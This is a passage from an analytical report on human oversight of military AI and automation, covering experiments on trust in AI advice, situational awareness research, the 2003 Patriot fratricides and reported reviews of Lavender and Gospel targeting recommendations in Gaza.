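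The gap between approval of human and AI recommendations can widen at high collateral damage even if people's opinion of the AI stays the same. Suppose an officer believes that human analysts are right 92% of the time and the AI 88%. The officer might require a source to be right at least 80% of the time for a strike that endangers few civilians, and so approve both recommendations, but require 90% for a strike that endangers many, and so approve only the one from the human analysts. Whether this difference counts as algorithm aversion depends on whether the AI really is less reliable, which researchers cannot determine by comparing approval rates.

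The researchers also tested whether explanations would change people's reactions. According to the abstract, reproduced in full in Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky goes further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap. A reader who commented on Schneier's post says the strike scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. Participants who could see some of the evidence may have had less need to judge a recommendation by who supplied it.

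A smaller gap does not necessarily mean better decisions. Participants could have become readier to approve sound recommendations, unsound ones or both, and telling which would require counting the two separately. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that explanations can also increase misplaced trust when they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort, particularly among people who know little about AI.

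The same reader noted that men, political conservatives and participants who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the outcome of a co-decision depends partly on who is on duty, even with an interface that makes people treat AI and human intelligence alike.

Senior American officers also gave heavy weight to civilian harm. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train people for the highest ranks. According to Brookings' *Trust but verify*, the survey produced nearly 100 usable responses and more than 800 ratings. Brookings describes the officers as a convenience sample, meaning people the researcher could easily reach, so they do not represent the American military as a whole.

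Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment, in which each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. Each description combined nine features at random, including the technology's purpose, its precision, how far it acted without human control, the number of civilians it killed and the rules that governed it. Because the features are set at random, researchers can compare the average ratings with and without a given feature, even though the other features also vary.

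Lushenko converted the trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that civilian deaths had the largest effect. The highest number of deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or about one and a quarter points on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with moderate precision, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation. Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with mixed human and machine control, and lowered it further when the purpose was a strike. Whether the technology worked on land, in the air or in space made no clear difference, nor did whether China or Russia also had it.

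Some officers had reservations that did not depend on how well AI performed. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that AI was a big part of the future. Officers nevertheless trusted manually operated systems less than those with mixed control.

These ratings show what officers say they value, which is useful to people who buy and regulate the systems, but not when officers would follow a recommendation. The officers also knew the number of civilian deaths when they rated each technology, so some may have given low ratings because they disapproved of the result, not because they doubted that the system works. Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to use force abroad, although the descriptions concerned a technology already in use in a war. Lushenko argues that officers probably apply similar standards at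 every level of war, but the experiment did not test this.

### Deciding whether to shoot

Some military software labels people, vehicles or weapons on live video. Its makers hope the labels will prevent mistakes. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes pessimists' fear that soldiers will take less care to avoid errors they can blame on a machine.

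In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested how labels affected trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each participant played a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away with a remotely controlled weapon. In video clips of about 20 seconds, a person appeared near the team and produced an object. In half of the clips the object was a rifle or a camera, and in the other half it was a gun or a phone. The gunner could aim with a mouse and click to shoot, or let the clip finish. The rules of engagement allowed the gunner to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent, so the correct decision was to shoot a person with a weapon and spare one with a camera or phone.

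Each participant saw 12 clips, of which a third had correct labels, a third had incorrect labels and a third had none. The labels had no significant effect on the first 54 participants, who watched clear footage. The researchers suspected that the objects had been too easy to see, so they dimmed and blurred the clips and recruited 27 more participants. Accuracy fell, but the labels still had no significant effect.

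| Correct decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No labels | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect labels | 75.9% | 72.2% |

The blurred round was too small to rule out an effect that would matter in battle. The 27 participants made 12 decisions each, which gave only 108 decisions for each type of label. Even if all of these were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of correct labels compared with incorrect ones would run from about 15 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The experiment gives some evidence against a very large benefit from correct labels in poor visibility, but it cannot distinguish a modest benefit from no benefit or from harm.

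Participants also had good reason to ignore the labels, because half of them were wrong, and a label that is right half the time provides no information in a choice between two actions. Many participants said that after they noticed the first mistake, they stopped trusting the AI in later clips. People lost trust in a similar way in earlier experiments on automation, but here the loss was justified. It is still unknown how the same cadets would treat labels that were right 95% of the time.

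The cadets made serious mistakes, so the labels could have helped them a lot. Most of the mistakes involved the camera, which the researchers had chosen for its unusual shape. According to their regression, when the footage was clear, the person wore military clothing and the label was incorrect, a cadet had about a 94% chance of correctly shooting if the object was a rifle, but only a 32% chance of correctly holding fire if it was a camera.

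Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that participants tended to hesitate before shooting. They report accuracy in clear footage of 96.1% for withholding fire and 68.9% for shooting. These figures fit the regression only if they are the percentages of the cadets' decisions to withhold fire and to shoot that were correct. On that reading, the cadets were too quick to fire, because about three in ten of the people they shot were holding a camera or a phone, while nearly all of those they spared were unarmed.

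Most participants also thought they had decided correctly even when they had not, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage. They tended to describe labels as helpful when the labels agreed with what they already thought. With blurred footage, 45% said incorrect labels had affected their decisions negatively and 38% said correct labels had affected them positively, but their accuracy showed no such pattern. Asking people how much an AI influences them is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

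### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, which explains much of the apparent conflict.

| Experiment | Decision | What the researchers compared | Accuracy of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine countries | Friendly or enemy aircraft | How often people changed their answer | 50% |
| West Point | Friendly or enemy aircraft | How often cadets and civilians followed wrong advice | 50% |
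| Israel | Approve a strike or not | Approval of AI and human intelligence | Not part of the comparison |
| Australia | Shoot or hold fire | Accuracy with correct, incorrect and no labels | 50% |
| US war colleges | How far to trust a technology | Ratings of different descriptions | No advice |

The Israeli and West Point results could both be true of the same people. The West Point study counted following wrong advice as bias, while the Israeli experiments tested whether people approved AI recommendations more or less readily than human ones. For example, an officer who approved 95% of strikes recommended by human analysts and 85% of those recommended by an AI would show aversion to the AI by the Israeli measure, but could still be approving most of its errors. The Israeli experiments therefore do not refute reports that officers in Gaza approved Lavender's recommendations within seconds,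 but they do count against the idea that soldiers defer to a recommendation merely because a computer made it.

People's ability to check the advice also matters. In the nine-country survey, harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. The cadets at West Point could compare the wings and tail with a guide, and resisted most wrong advice. The Australians believed they could see for themselves, and relied on what they saw. Lushenko cites a 2024 experiment by Colin Holbrook and colleagues that is consistent with this. Civilian participants saw images only briefly, decided whether they showed an enemy or a civilian, and then heard a robot's opinion. When the robot disagreed, which it did at random, participants reversed most of their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially.

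This pattern is more useful than any general claim that soldiers trust AI too much or too little. It suggests that over-reliance is most likely where the reviewer has the least independent evidence. An analyst looking at a clear image of a launcher can check the label, but an officer given a name and a score derived from thousands of phone records usually cannot check them, at least not quickly. None of the experiments with military participants tested the second kind of judgement against a known right answer.

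The stakes seem to have the opposite effect, making people more cautious. Concern about civilian deaths strongly influenced the Israeli participants and the American officers, whereas a mistake about an aircraft in a survey had no stated victims. But all the stakes were imaginary. Rejecting a strike on screen has no consequences, while an officer in combat who rejects a correct recommendation may leave a launcher free to fire at friendly troops. Participants may also behave more carefully because they know researchers are watching. Both effects would make people look more cautious in an experiment than in war.

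The accuracy of the advice probably has the same effect. Armed forces would not knowingly field a detector that was wrong half the time. Experimenters use such high error rates because they need to observe how people respond to errors, and observing rare errors takes many trials. If a participant makes ten decisions with a system that is right 99% of the time, there is about a 90% chance that no error will occur. But frequent errors also remind people to stay alert, as they did in Australia. Since people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, the rates of these errors at West Point may be lower than they would be with a system that has worked well for months.

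### Conditions that no experiment reproduced

None of the experiments required a person to review hundreds of recommendations in a day, or to keep doing so for weeks. Participants in the aircraft surveys made ten decisions each, and the Australian cadets made 12. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a report that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people shared the work.

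The experiments were too short to show the effects of fatigue. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session took about 20. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues note that their participants had no time to get tired, and that some complained that even the 20-second clips felt too long. Lushenko adds that the officers faced none of the anxiety or lack of sleep of a crisis. A tired reviewer will probably check less. Whether that leads to more approvals depends on which answer takes less effort. Fatigue should increase approvals if approving takes one click and rejecting requires a written reason, but it may reduce them if an officer must justify each strike and can let a recommendation lapse.

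The participants also decided alone and had no commander to satisfy. In a real targeting cell, a superior may want more targets by the evening, or may have warned staff that another civilian death will end their careers. Either message could change how people use the machine's advice without changing their opinion of it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The error would then originate with the senior officers who wrote the procedures, and a survey of individual operators would not detect its cause. Kahn and colleagues propose laboratory experiments with whole teams, in which researchers could vary the orders as well as the advice.

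## Situational awareness and what automation does to it

The experiments above mostly asked people to judge one image or one recommendation at a time. An operator in the field has to follow many moving objects at once, and can correct a machine's mistake only by knowing the facts it got wrong. Engineers call that knowledge situational awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, later chief scientist of the US Air Force, is perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean and foreseeing what they will do next.

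### Three levels on one screen

Suppose a new track appears on an air-defence operator's radar screen, 60 km away. At level 1, perception, the operator notices the track and reads its speed, height, heading and transponder reply. At level 2, comprehension, the operator combines these readings, relates them to the task, and concludes that an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route at 650 km/h is probably an airliner. At level 3, projection, the operator expects it to pass high overhead in five or six minutes. If it turns and dives instead, the operator has an early reason to doubt that it is an airliner.

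People don't always work upwards through the levels. An operator who knows the airline timetable may expect a flight before the radar picks it up. But a mistake at a low level usually leads to mistakes at higher ones. When the coordinator on the Vincennes reported that the airliner was descending, he got a level 1 fact wrong, and the officers who relied on him expected an attack.

A system can display information without its operators being aware of it. The ship's computer had the correct altitude, but the people deciding whether to fire didn't know it. More data can even reduce awareness if it makes the one important figure harder to find.

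Workload, the effort a task demands, is also separate from situational awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task. Low workload does not guarantee awareness either, since the attention of a supervisor with nothing to do may wander.

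Nor does confidence, since the Australian cadets felt surer with blurred footage but were less accurate.

### Measuring what an operator knows

Endsley's own method for measuring situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers stop a simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and question the operator. An air-defence operator might have to mark every track within 50 km, say which are hostile, and name the one that will reach the defended area first. The researchers then score the answers against the simulator's record, separately for each level of awareness.

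The best-known alternative, Richard Taylor's Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to rate themselves after the task. They rate the demands on their attention (D), the attention they had available (S) and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is

U − (D − S)

The two methods can disagree partly because people cannot report what they do not know they missed. An operator who saw six of eight aircraft, and believes there were only six, may sincerely give their understanding the highest rating. People may also rate themselves by how the exercise ended, and can mistake a lucky guess for understanding.

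The SART formula also mixes awareness with workload. Suppose an operator rates understanding at 5 out of 7 and available attention at 4. In a quiet exercise with a demand rating of 2, the score is 7. In a busy exercise with a demand rating of 6, the score drops to 3, although the operator's understanding rating is the same.

One weakness of SAGAT is that it tests memory. An operator who knows where to look up an aircraft's altitude but has not memorised it scores lower, even though memorising it may not matter in practice. Researchers also choose the questions, so they decide in advance what is relevant. SAGAT requires pausing the task, which is impossible in combat, so evidence about awareness in real incidents comes from recordings and recollection.

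High awareness does not ensure a good result. In *The Validity of Situation Awareness for Performance*, Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) pooled studies to test the common assumption that awareness is critical to performance, and found only a limited link on average. An operator can understand an attack perfectly but have no missile that can stop it, or understand little and still succeed because the machine happens to be right. Awareness matters most when the machine is wrong and the person still has time to act, which may be rare in an experiment.

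### How supervisors fall out of the loop

In a 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the remaining human job harder. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's research, which began with wartime radar operators, and concluded that even a motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, because the machine usually fails when conditions are abnormal.

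Bainbridge also argued that when designers give a decision to a computer because it can weigh more data more quickly than a person can, the person cannot check in real time whether the decision is correct. They can only judge whether it looks acceptable. This limit applies directly to target recommendations.

Later researchers called the result the out-of-the-loop problem. A supervisor loses awareness and skill, and so is slow to detect and correct a failure. The problem can develop in four steps.

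1. **Less active processing.** Someone who classifies an aircraft by hand has to compare its speed, height and route, and remembers them better for having used them. Someone who reads the label "hostile" can skip the comparison.
2. **Weaker monitoring.** After many correct labels, checking seems to achieve little, and attention moves to other tasks.
3. **Lost practice.** Over months, the operator classifies fewer aircraft unaided and becomes slower and less accurate at it.
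4. **Slow recovery.** When the machine fails, the operator has to notice the failure, rebuild a picture of the situation and then use a skill that has faded. Meanwhile the aircraft keeps moving.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of this sequence in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (1995). People made navigation decisions with different levels of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Some worked without it, some received its advice, some had to approve its choice, some could only veto it, and for others it decided alone. When the system then failed and everyone had to decide unaided, people with lower awareness took longer. The amount of awareness they lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

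Participants in the automated conditions could still report the basic data, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause, which suggests the first step above rather than the second. The experiment could not test the third step because it was too short for participants to lose skills.

Aviation incidents suggest that poor monitoring plays a larger role. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review for the research organisation MITRE, describes an analysis by Debra Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents reported between 1986 and 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common awareness error, usually because another task had distracted the crew. In the classic example, the crew of an airliner that crashed near Miami in 1972 were working on a faulty landing-gear light and did not notice that the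 autopilot had stopped holding their altitude.

The two findings need not conflict, since people in the laboratory task had little else to do, while pilots have many other tasks in the cockpit. Incident reports may also overstate how often perception fails, because a pilot can easily recall not looking at an instrument but may never find out that they misunderstood what it showed.

People who notice an automated aid failing do not always take over. In an experiment by Victor Riley that Gawron describes, a third of the pilots kept using an aid the whole time it was failing. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance (2014)* offers some evidence that keeping one decision makes people more alert to their other tasks. Pilots tracked a course and monitored instruments by hand while a computer helped with targeting. They responded faster to the instruments when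 the computer found and identified the target but left weapon release to them than when it also fired. The experiment does not show whether they would have caught a wrong identification.

Supervisors also need to know what the machine itself is doing. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. According to slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, the crew may have meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet a minute. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the crew, but according to *Machine Failing*, later investigations found problems with the navigation software. Sailors had unintentionally transferred the steering to another console, and the helmsman believed the ship had lost steering.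 In both cases, people could have made the same mistake even if they knew a great deal about the outside world.

### Does more automation mean a harder fall?

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared more and less automated versions of a system. Within each experiment, they ranked the versions by degree of automation, ranked the results, and measured how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 (every increase in automation came with a lower result) to 1 (every increase came with a higher one).

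| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situational awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens had named this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The averages combine mixed results. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the 11 studies, did not change in four and rose in two. The method uses only rankings, so it does not measure the size of the losses. A value of −1 could mean that people took a second longer to react or that they crashed.

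Endsley herself ran one of the studies in which awareness rose. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), she and David Kaber had 30 people perform a simulated control task with varying help from a computer. When the computer selected among the options, people had a lower workload and higher awareness. When the computer carried out the chosen option, people did better in normal operation but recovered worse after a failure. These results are a reason to judge each automated function separately, as Parasuraman and colleagues recommended a year later.

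The most quoted finding of the meta-analysis is that the harm increases sharply when a machine goes from analysing information to selecting an action. For a targeting system, this would be the difference between labelling a launcher and recommending a strike on it. Six studies crossed this boundary, but only two of them measured performance after a failure, so the average correlation of −0.90 for that measure comes from just two experiments. The idea is still plausible, because people who must choose an action have a reason to study the evidence.

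Most participants in the pooled studies were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies used anyone else, and that these four give little support to the pattern. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect of automation.

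Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then tested licensed professional crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The crews worked through realistic procedures, which software automated to different degrees. They had higher situational awareness with more automation, the opposite of the prediction, and performed no worse when something failed.

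Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

- The failure was a stuck valve in the plant. The procedure software kept working, so the crews never had to cope with an automated aid that was wrong.
- The awareness test asked which readings were important. A crew could know that a valve mattered without knowing whether it was open.
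- The operators' own ratings of whether they felt out of the loop did fit the predicted pattern.
- Only eight crews took part, which may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The experiment had no measure of routine performance with which to compare performance after a failure.

Jamieson and Skraaning held to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020).

For military co-decision, the first objection matters most. A crew whose software correctly guides it through an emergency is like an air-defence crew whose system correctly warns of an attack. Automation may well improve awareness in that case, and the nuclear experiment is some evidence that it does. The experiment is much weaker evidence about a crew whose system displays a missile that does not exist. Jamieson and Skraaning are still right that designers cannot apply numbers from students on simple tasks to a trained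 crew. The direction of the effect when the automation itself fails is fairly well supported, but its size among professionals is unknown.

Experiments on operators supervising drones have not settled whether automation changes situational awareness. Two studies that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss put military participants in simulated drone missions, and neither found that more automation changed awareness. In one of them, people planned routes worse with more automation, even during normal operation. That study had six participants and the other had three in each condition, so both could easily have missed a real effect. The fall in awareness that Endsley and colleagues found in 2024 came with higher workload. This matters because one of the main reasons to automate drones is to let each operator supervise more of them. If a force uses the time saved to double the number of drones per operator,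 the operator may be as busy as before and know less about each drone.

### What machines add, and what fusion hides

Without machines, commanders would know far less. No person could read everything that feeds Maven, let alone notice that a radio signal in one source and a vehicle in another belong to the same unit. Software can combine, or fuse, such reports into a single track on one map. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes the hope that AI can turn streams of sensor data into a "glass battlefield" and free people to spend more time on larger choices, including how to comply with the law.

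Kahn also gives an example in which a person should stay out of the loop. When a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the Navy instructs the pilot to watch the launch closely but keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the right angle more reliably than the pilot would. This works because launches are much alike and the Navy can measure how often the computer gets the angle right, neither of which is true of a battle against an enemy who uses decoys.

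Fusion saves attention by leaving out details, including some that a reviewer would need to question the result, such as the source of each report. Suppose a track is equally likely to be hostile or friendly, and a sensor reports "hostile" four times as often for hostile aircraft as for friendly ones. One such report makes the odds 4 to 1, or 80%. Two independent reports make them 16 to 1, or 94%. But if the second report is the first one relayed over another network, the correct figure is still 80%. An officer who sees only "94% hostile" cannot tell whether the system has counted the same evidence twice.

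Another is the age of the data. A lorry travelling at 60 km/h can be 5 km away after five minutes, so if its reported position is five minutes old, it could be anywhere within an area of almost 80 square kilometres, even though the map may still show it as a point.

A single score can also hide why the system is uncertain. A figure of 50% might mean that two good sensors give conflicting readings, or that no sensor has detected anything useful and the system is using its starting assumption. In the first case the officer should find out which sensor is wrong, and in the second they need another sensor.

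Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a way to distinguish these cases when a fighter pilot has to identify another aircraft. Their system, which they designed at the US Air Force's graduate school, records for each sensor how strongly the evidence supports an identification, how strongly it counts against it, and how much remains unknown. The pilot sees the overall answer and any conflict in the evidence behind it. In one example, the overall answer is "enemy", but one sensor also supports "neutral". The pilot can then decide which sensors to rely on or look for more information.

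Reading all this takes time, and Couch and Miller accept that, for a single decision, a person cannot be in the loop while AI makes the decision faster. They would have the pilot be on the loop to supervise the sensors and the fusion, and in the loop for the final identification. That seems a reasonable division, but it means the pilot makes the final decision using evidence they have only partly checked.

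### Whose awareness?

Endsley treats awareness as something in people's heads. A team has good awareness if each member knows what they need to know for their own job. Two members also need shared awareness of whatever matters to both jobs, such as which aircraft the battery is about to engage. They do not need to know all the same things, and trying to tell everyone everything would overload them.

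Neville Stanton and colleagues argued in 2006 that situational awareness can belong to a whole system of people and equipment. In a warship's operations room, for example, one sailor knows about the sonar contact, another knows how much fuel the helicopter has, and a display shows the positions of both. Nobody knows all of this, but the crew can act on it if the right information reaches the right person in time. Supporters of this view, which they call distributed situational awareness, think researchers should study how information passes between people and machines as well as what each person can remember.

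Endsley's main objection is that a display holds information but is not aware of anything. The Vincennes's computer held the aircraft's correct altitude, but the captain did not know it. A theory in which the ship counted as having good awareness because of its computer's data would leave out this fact, the most important one about the accident.

Stanton's approach does not require an investigator to credit the ship with awareness, because it also covers whether information reached the person who needed it. An investigator using it would examine the ship's displays and spoken reports, while one using Endsley's would identify what the captain and his adviser did not know. An investigation needs both answers, and much of the dispute is about what to call awareness. But the definition matters in practice, because a force that counts data anywhere in its network as awareness can conclude that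 an operator was well informed just because the data existed.

A machine's "awareness" need not involve experience. Air-defence software detects a track, classifies it and predicts its path, which resembles the three levels of situational awareness, and researchers could score its answers to SAGAT's questions. But the software can answer every question within its categories correctly and still have no way to represent a fact outside them. If it must classify a track as an aircraft or a missile, it needs another way to record that the track may be a product of radar interference. A report that the categories do not fit would be more useful to the supervisor than another confident label.

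### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, three days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the symbol on the Patriot operators' screen showed it coming straight at them. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of the board of inquiry.

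The board identified several reasons for the crew's poor situational awareness. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, probably because the transponder had failed. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through another unit and lacked the wider air picture. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused more on recognising generic threats than on the threats in Iraq or on spotting false alarms. The board thought a better view of the wider situation would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

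Of the three levels, the crew went wrong at comprehension. They perceived what was on the screen, and their projection followed from the label, since a missile heading for a radar will hit it. They had almost nothing to correct the mistake with. The out-of-the-loop problem therefore explains only part of this case, because a more alert crew would have seen the same symbol and the same missing reply. The crew could still have questioned the label, for example by comparing the track's speed and height with those of a real missile, but the Army had given them little practice in doing so.

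After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They had units leave Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, describes this change in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either did not know or forgot, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was available. The missile flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, locked onto an American Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

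This was partly a failure of awareness about the machine, as at Strasbourg. The director misjudged the track, but would still have had time to reconsider if "ready" had meant what it sounded like. The standby arrangement was supposed to put a person back in the loop. In a sense it did, because nothing could fire without a human order, but the person who gave the order did not realise it was the decision to fire.

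Both incidents occurred when there were many friendly aircraft in the air and very few enemy missiles. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. Under those conditions, even a very low error rate is dangerous. If the system mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms, and almost a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. In fact, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

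The task force found that the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that air-defence units lacked the links to combine data from their various sensors. A Patriot battery could be largely alone on the battlefield. The task force also criticised the largely automatic way of operating, in which crews were trained to trust the software. It considered this better suited to heavy missile attacks than to the war the coalition was fighting. It recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

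Hawley traces the mismatch to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything arriving there would have been a warhead, and failure to fire would have been catastrophic. Patriot works lower down, among airliners, friendly jets and confusing radar returns. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence an engagement once it had begun. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use that mode.

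The 1991 Gulf War changed this practice. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a crew to work through each step by hand, so operators switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley argues that apparent success made the Army complacent. It then used less experienced crews and trained them less, although anecdotal reports from the war had described near misses with friendly aircraft.

After the shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane asked how to establish vigilance when the job was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is largely that nobody can, because people are so poor at sustained monitoring that it may be unreasonable to expect them to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He also warns that a system operated by a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew formally has a veto.

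Hawley had argued against relying on automatic mode for years, so he had an interest in reading the shootdowns as proof. However, he had described the dangers in a 1992 working paper, and a technical specialist on the Army's own inquiry told him that he had predicted everything that happened. The British board and the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about training, though both gave more weight than he does to missing links and failed identification equipment, which better vigilance would not have fixed.

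Hawley does not want to get rid of automatic mode either. He accepts that a large salvo of ballistic missiles would overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling each engagement. The reaction to the second shootdown shows the risk of requiring too much human control. The Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time for such a request, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the war, although no more missiles came.

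The Army later added checks to the chain of decisions and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. In 2017, Hawley thought training was still too short and soldiers changed jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews still made the kinds of mistakes seen in 2003, especially when something unexpected happened.

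## Reviewing AI-recommended targets at speed: Gaza and Iran

A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide how to respond to an incoming missile. When the target is a building, or a person an army has watched for months, commanders largely control the pace, because they decide how many targets to strike in a day and how many people check the list. Software can now lengthen that list very quickly, and critics argue that in both Gaza and Iran the checking did not keep up. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed soldiers and officials, so the strength of each claim depends on who made it and who has denied it.

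### Lavender's 37,000 names

The best-known account of Lavender appeared in April 2024 in two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. In it, six unnamed intelligence officers described the first weeks of the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents by how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found roughly 90% correct. The army then let officers use the list without examining the evidence behind each name. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites these reports, in which soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp", as a sign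 that a human in the loop may add little.

A check of that kind can catch only one sort of mistake. According to the same officers, Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, men who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. A man wrongly marked because of a second-hand phone would still pass the check. The reviewer catches almost none of these errors, so for them the pair is no more accurate than the software alone.

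At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list would be there wrongly. This figure doesn't estimate wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list. The rate comes from the army's own sample, and outsiders don't know how strictly its checkers defined a militant.

The Israeli military rejected the account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the legal definitions and the military's own further restrictions. The first claim is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk by a colonel who led AI work in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. The colonel described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members from their similarity to known ones, and added that people made the decisions. It is therefore well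 established that Israel has used software to suggest people as targets, but how carefully officers checked the suggestions remains in dispute.

Kahn and colleagues, who doubt the 20-second claim, rely on a Washington Post investigation from December 2024. Its sources said the military had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a prediction by Lavender, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. This supports Kahn and colleagues' view that the thresholds commanders chose mattered more than officers' haste. But a soldier told the Post that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any confirmation, which is closer to what +972 reported.

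The two accounts may describe different stages of the process. One officer could spend an hour finding a confirming source, and another could then take 20 seconds to release the file for a strike. Those 20 seconds would reveal little about the whole process unless nobody had done the earlier work.

On either account, the main failure was in the organisation's rules. If the army told officers to treat the list as good enough, those who approved targets quickly were following orders and did not necessarily trust the list. Their quick approvals would then be consistent with the experiments in which Israeli personnel were warier of intelligence from an AI.

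The volume of targets was also a concern with Gospel, which proposes buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but that in the fighting of May 2021 the machine produced 100 a day, half of which the military attacked. An unnamed officer told +972 that targeting staff felt judged by how many targets they generated and had no time to study any of them in depth.

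The military has described its goal for Gospel as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's own identification. This goal makes sense if the person reaches a conclusion first and engineers then improve the machine, but if the person sees the recommendation first, a complete match could equally mean that the person is approving recommendations without checking them.

### The school at Minab

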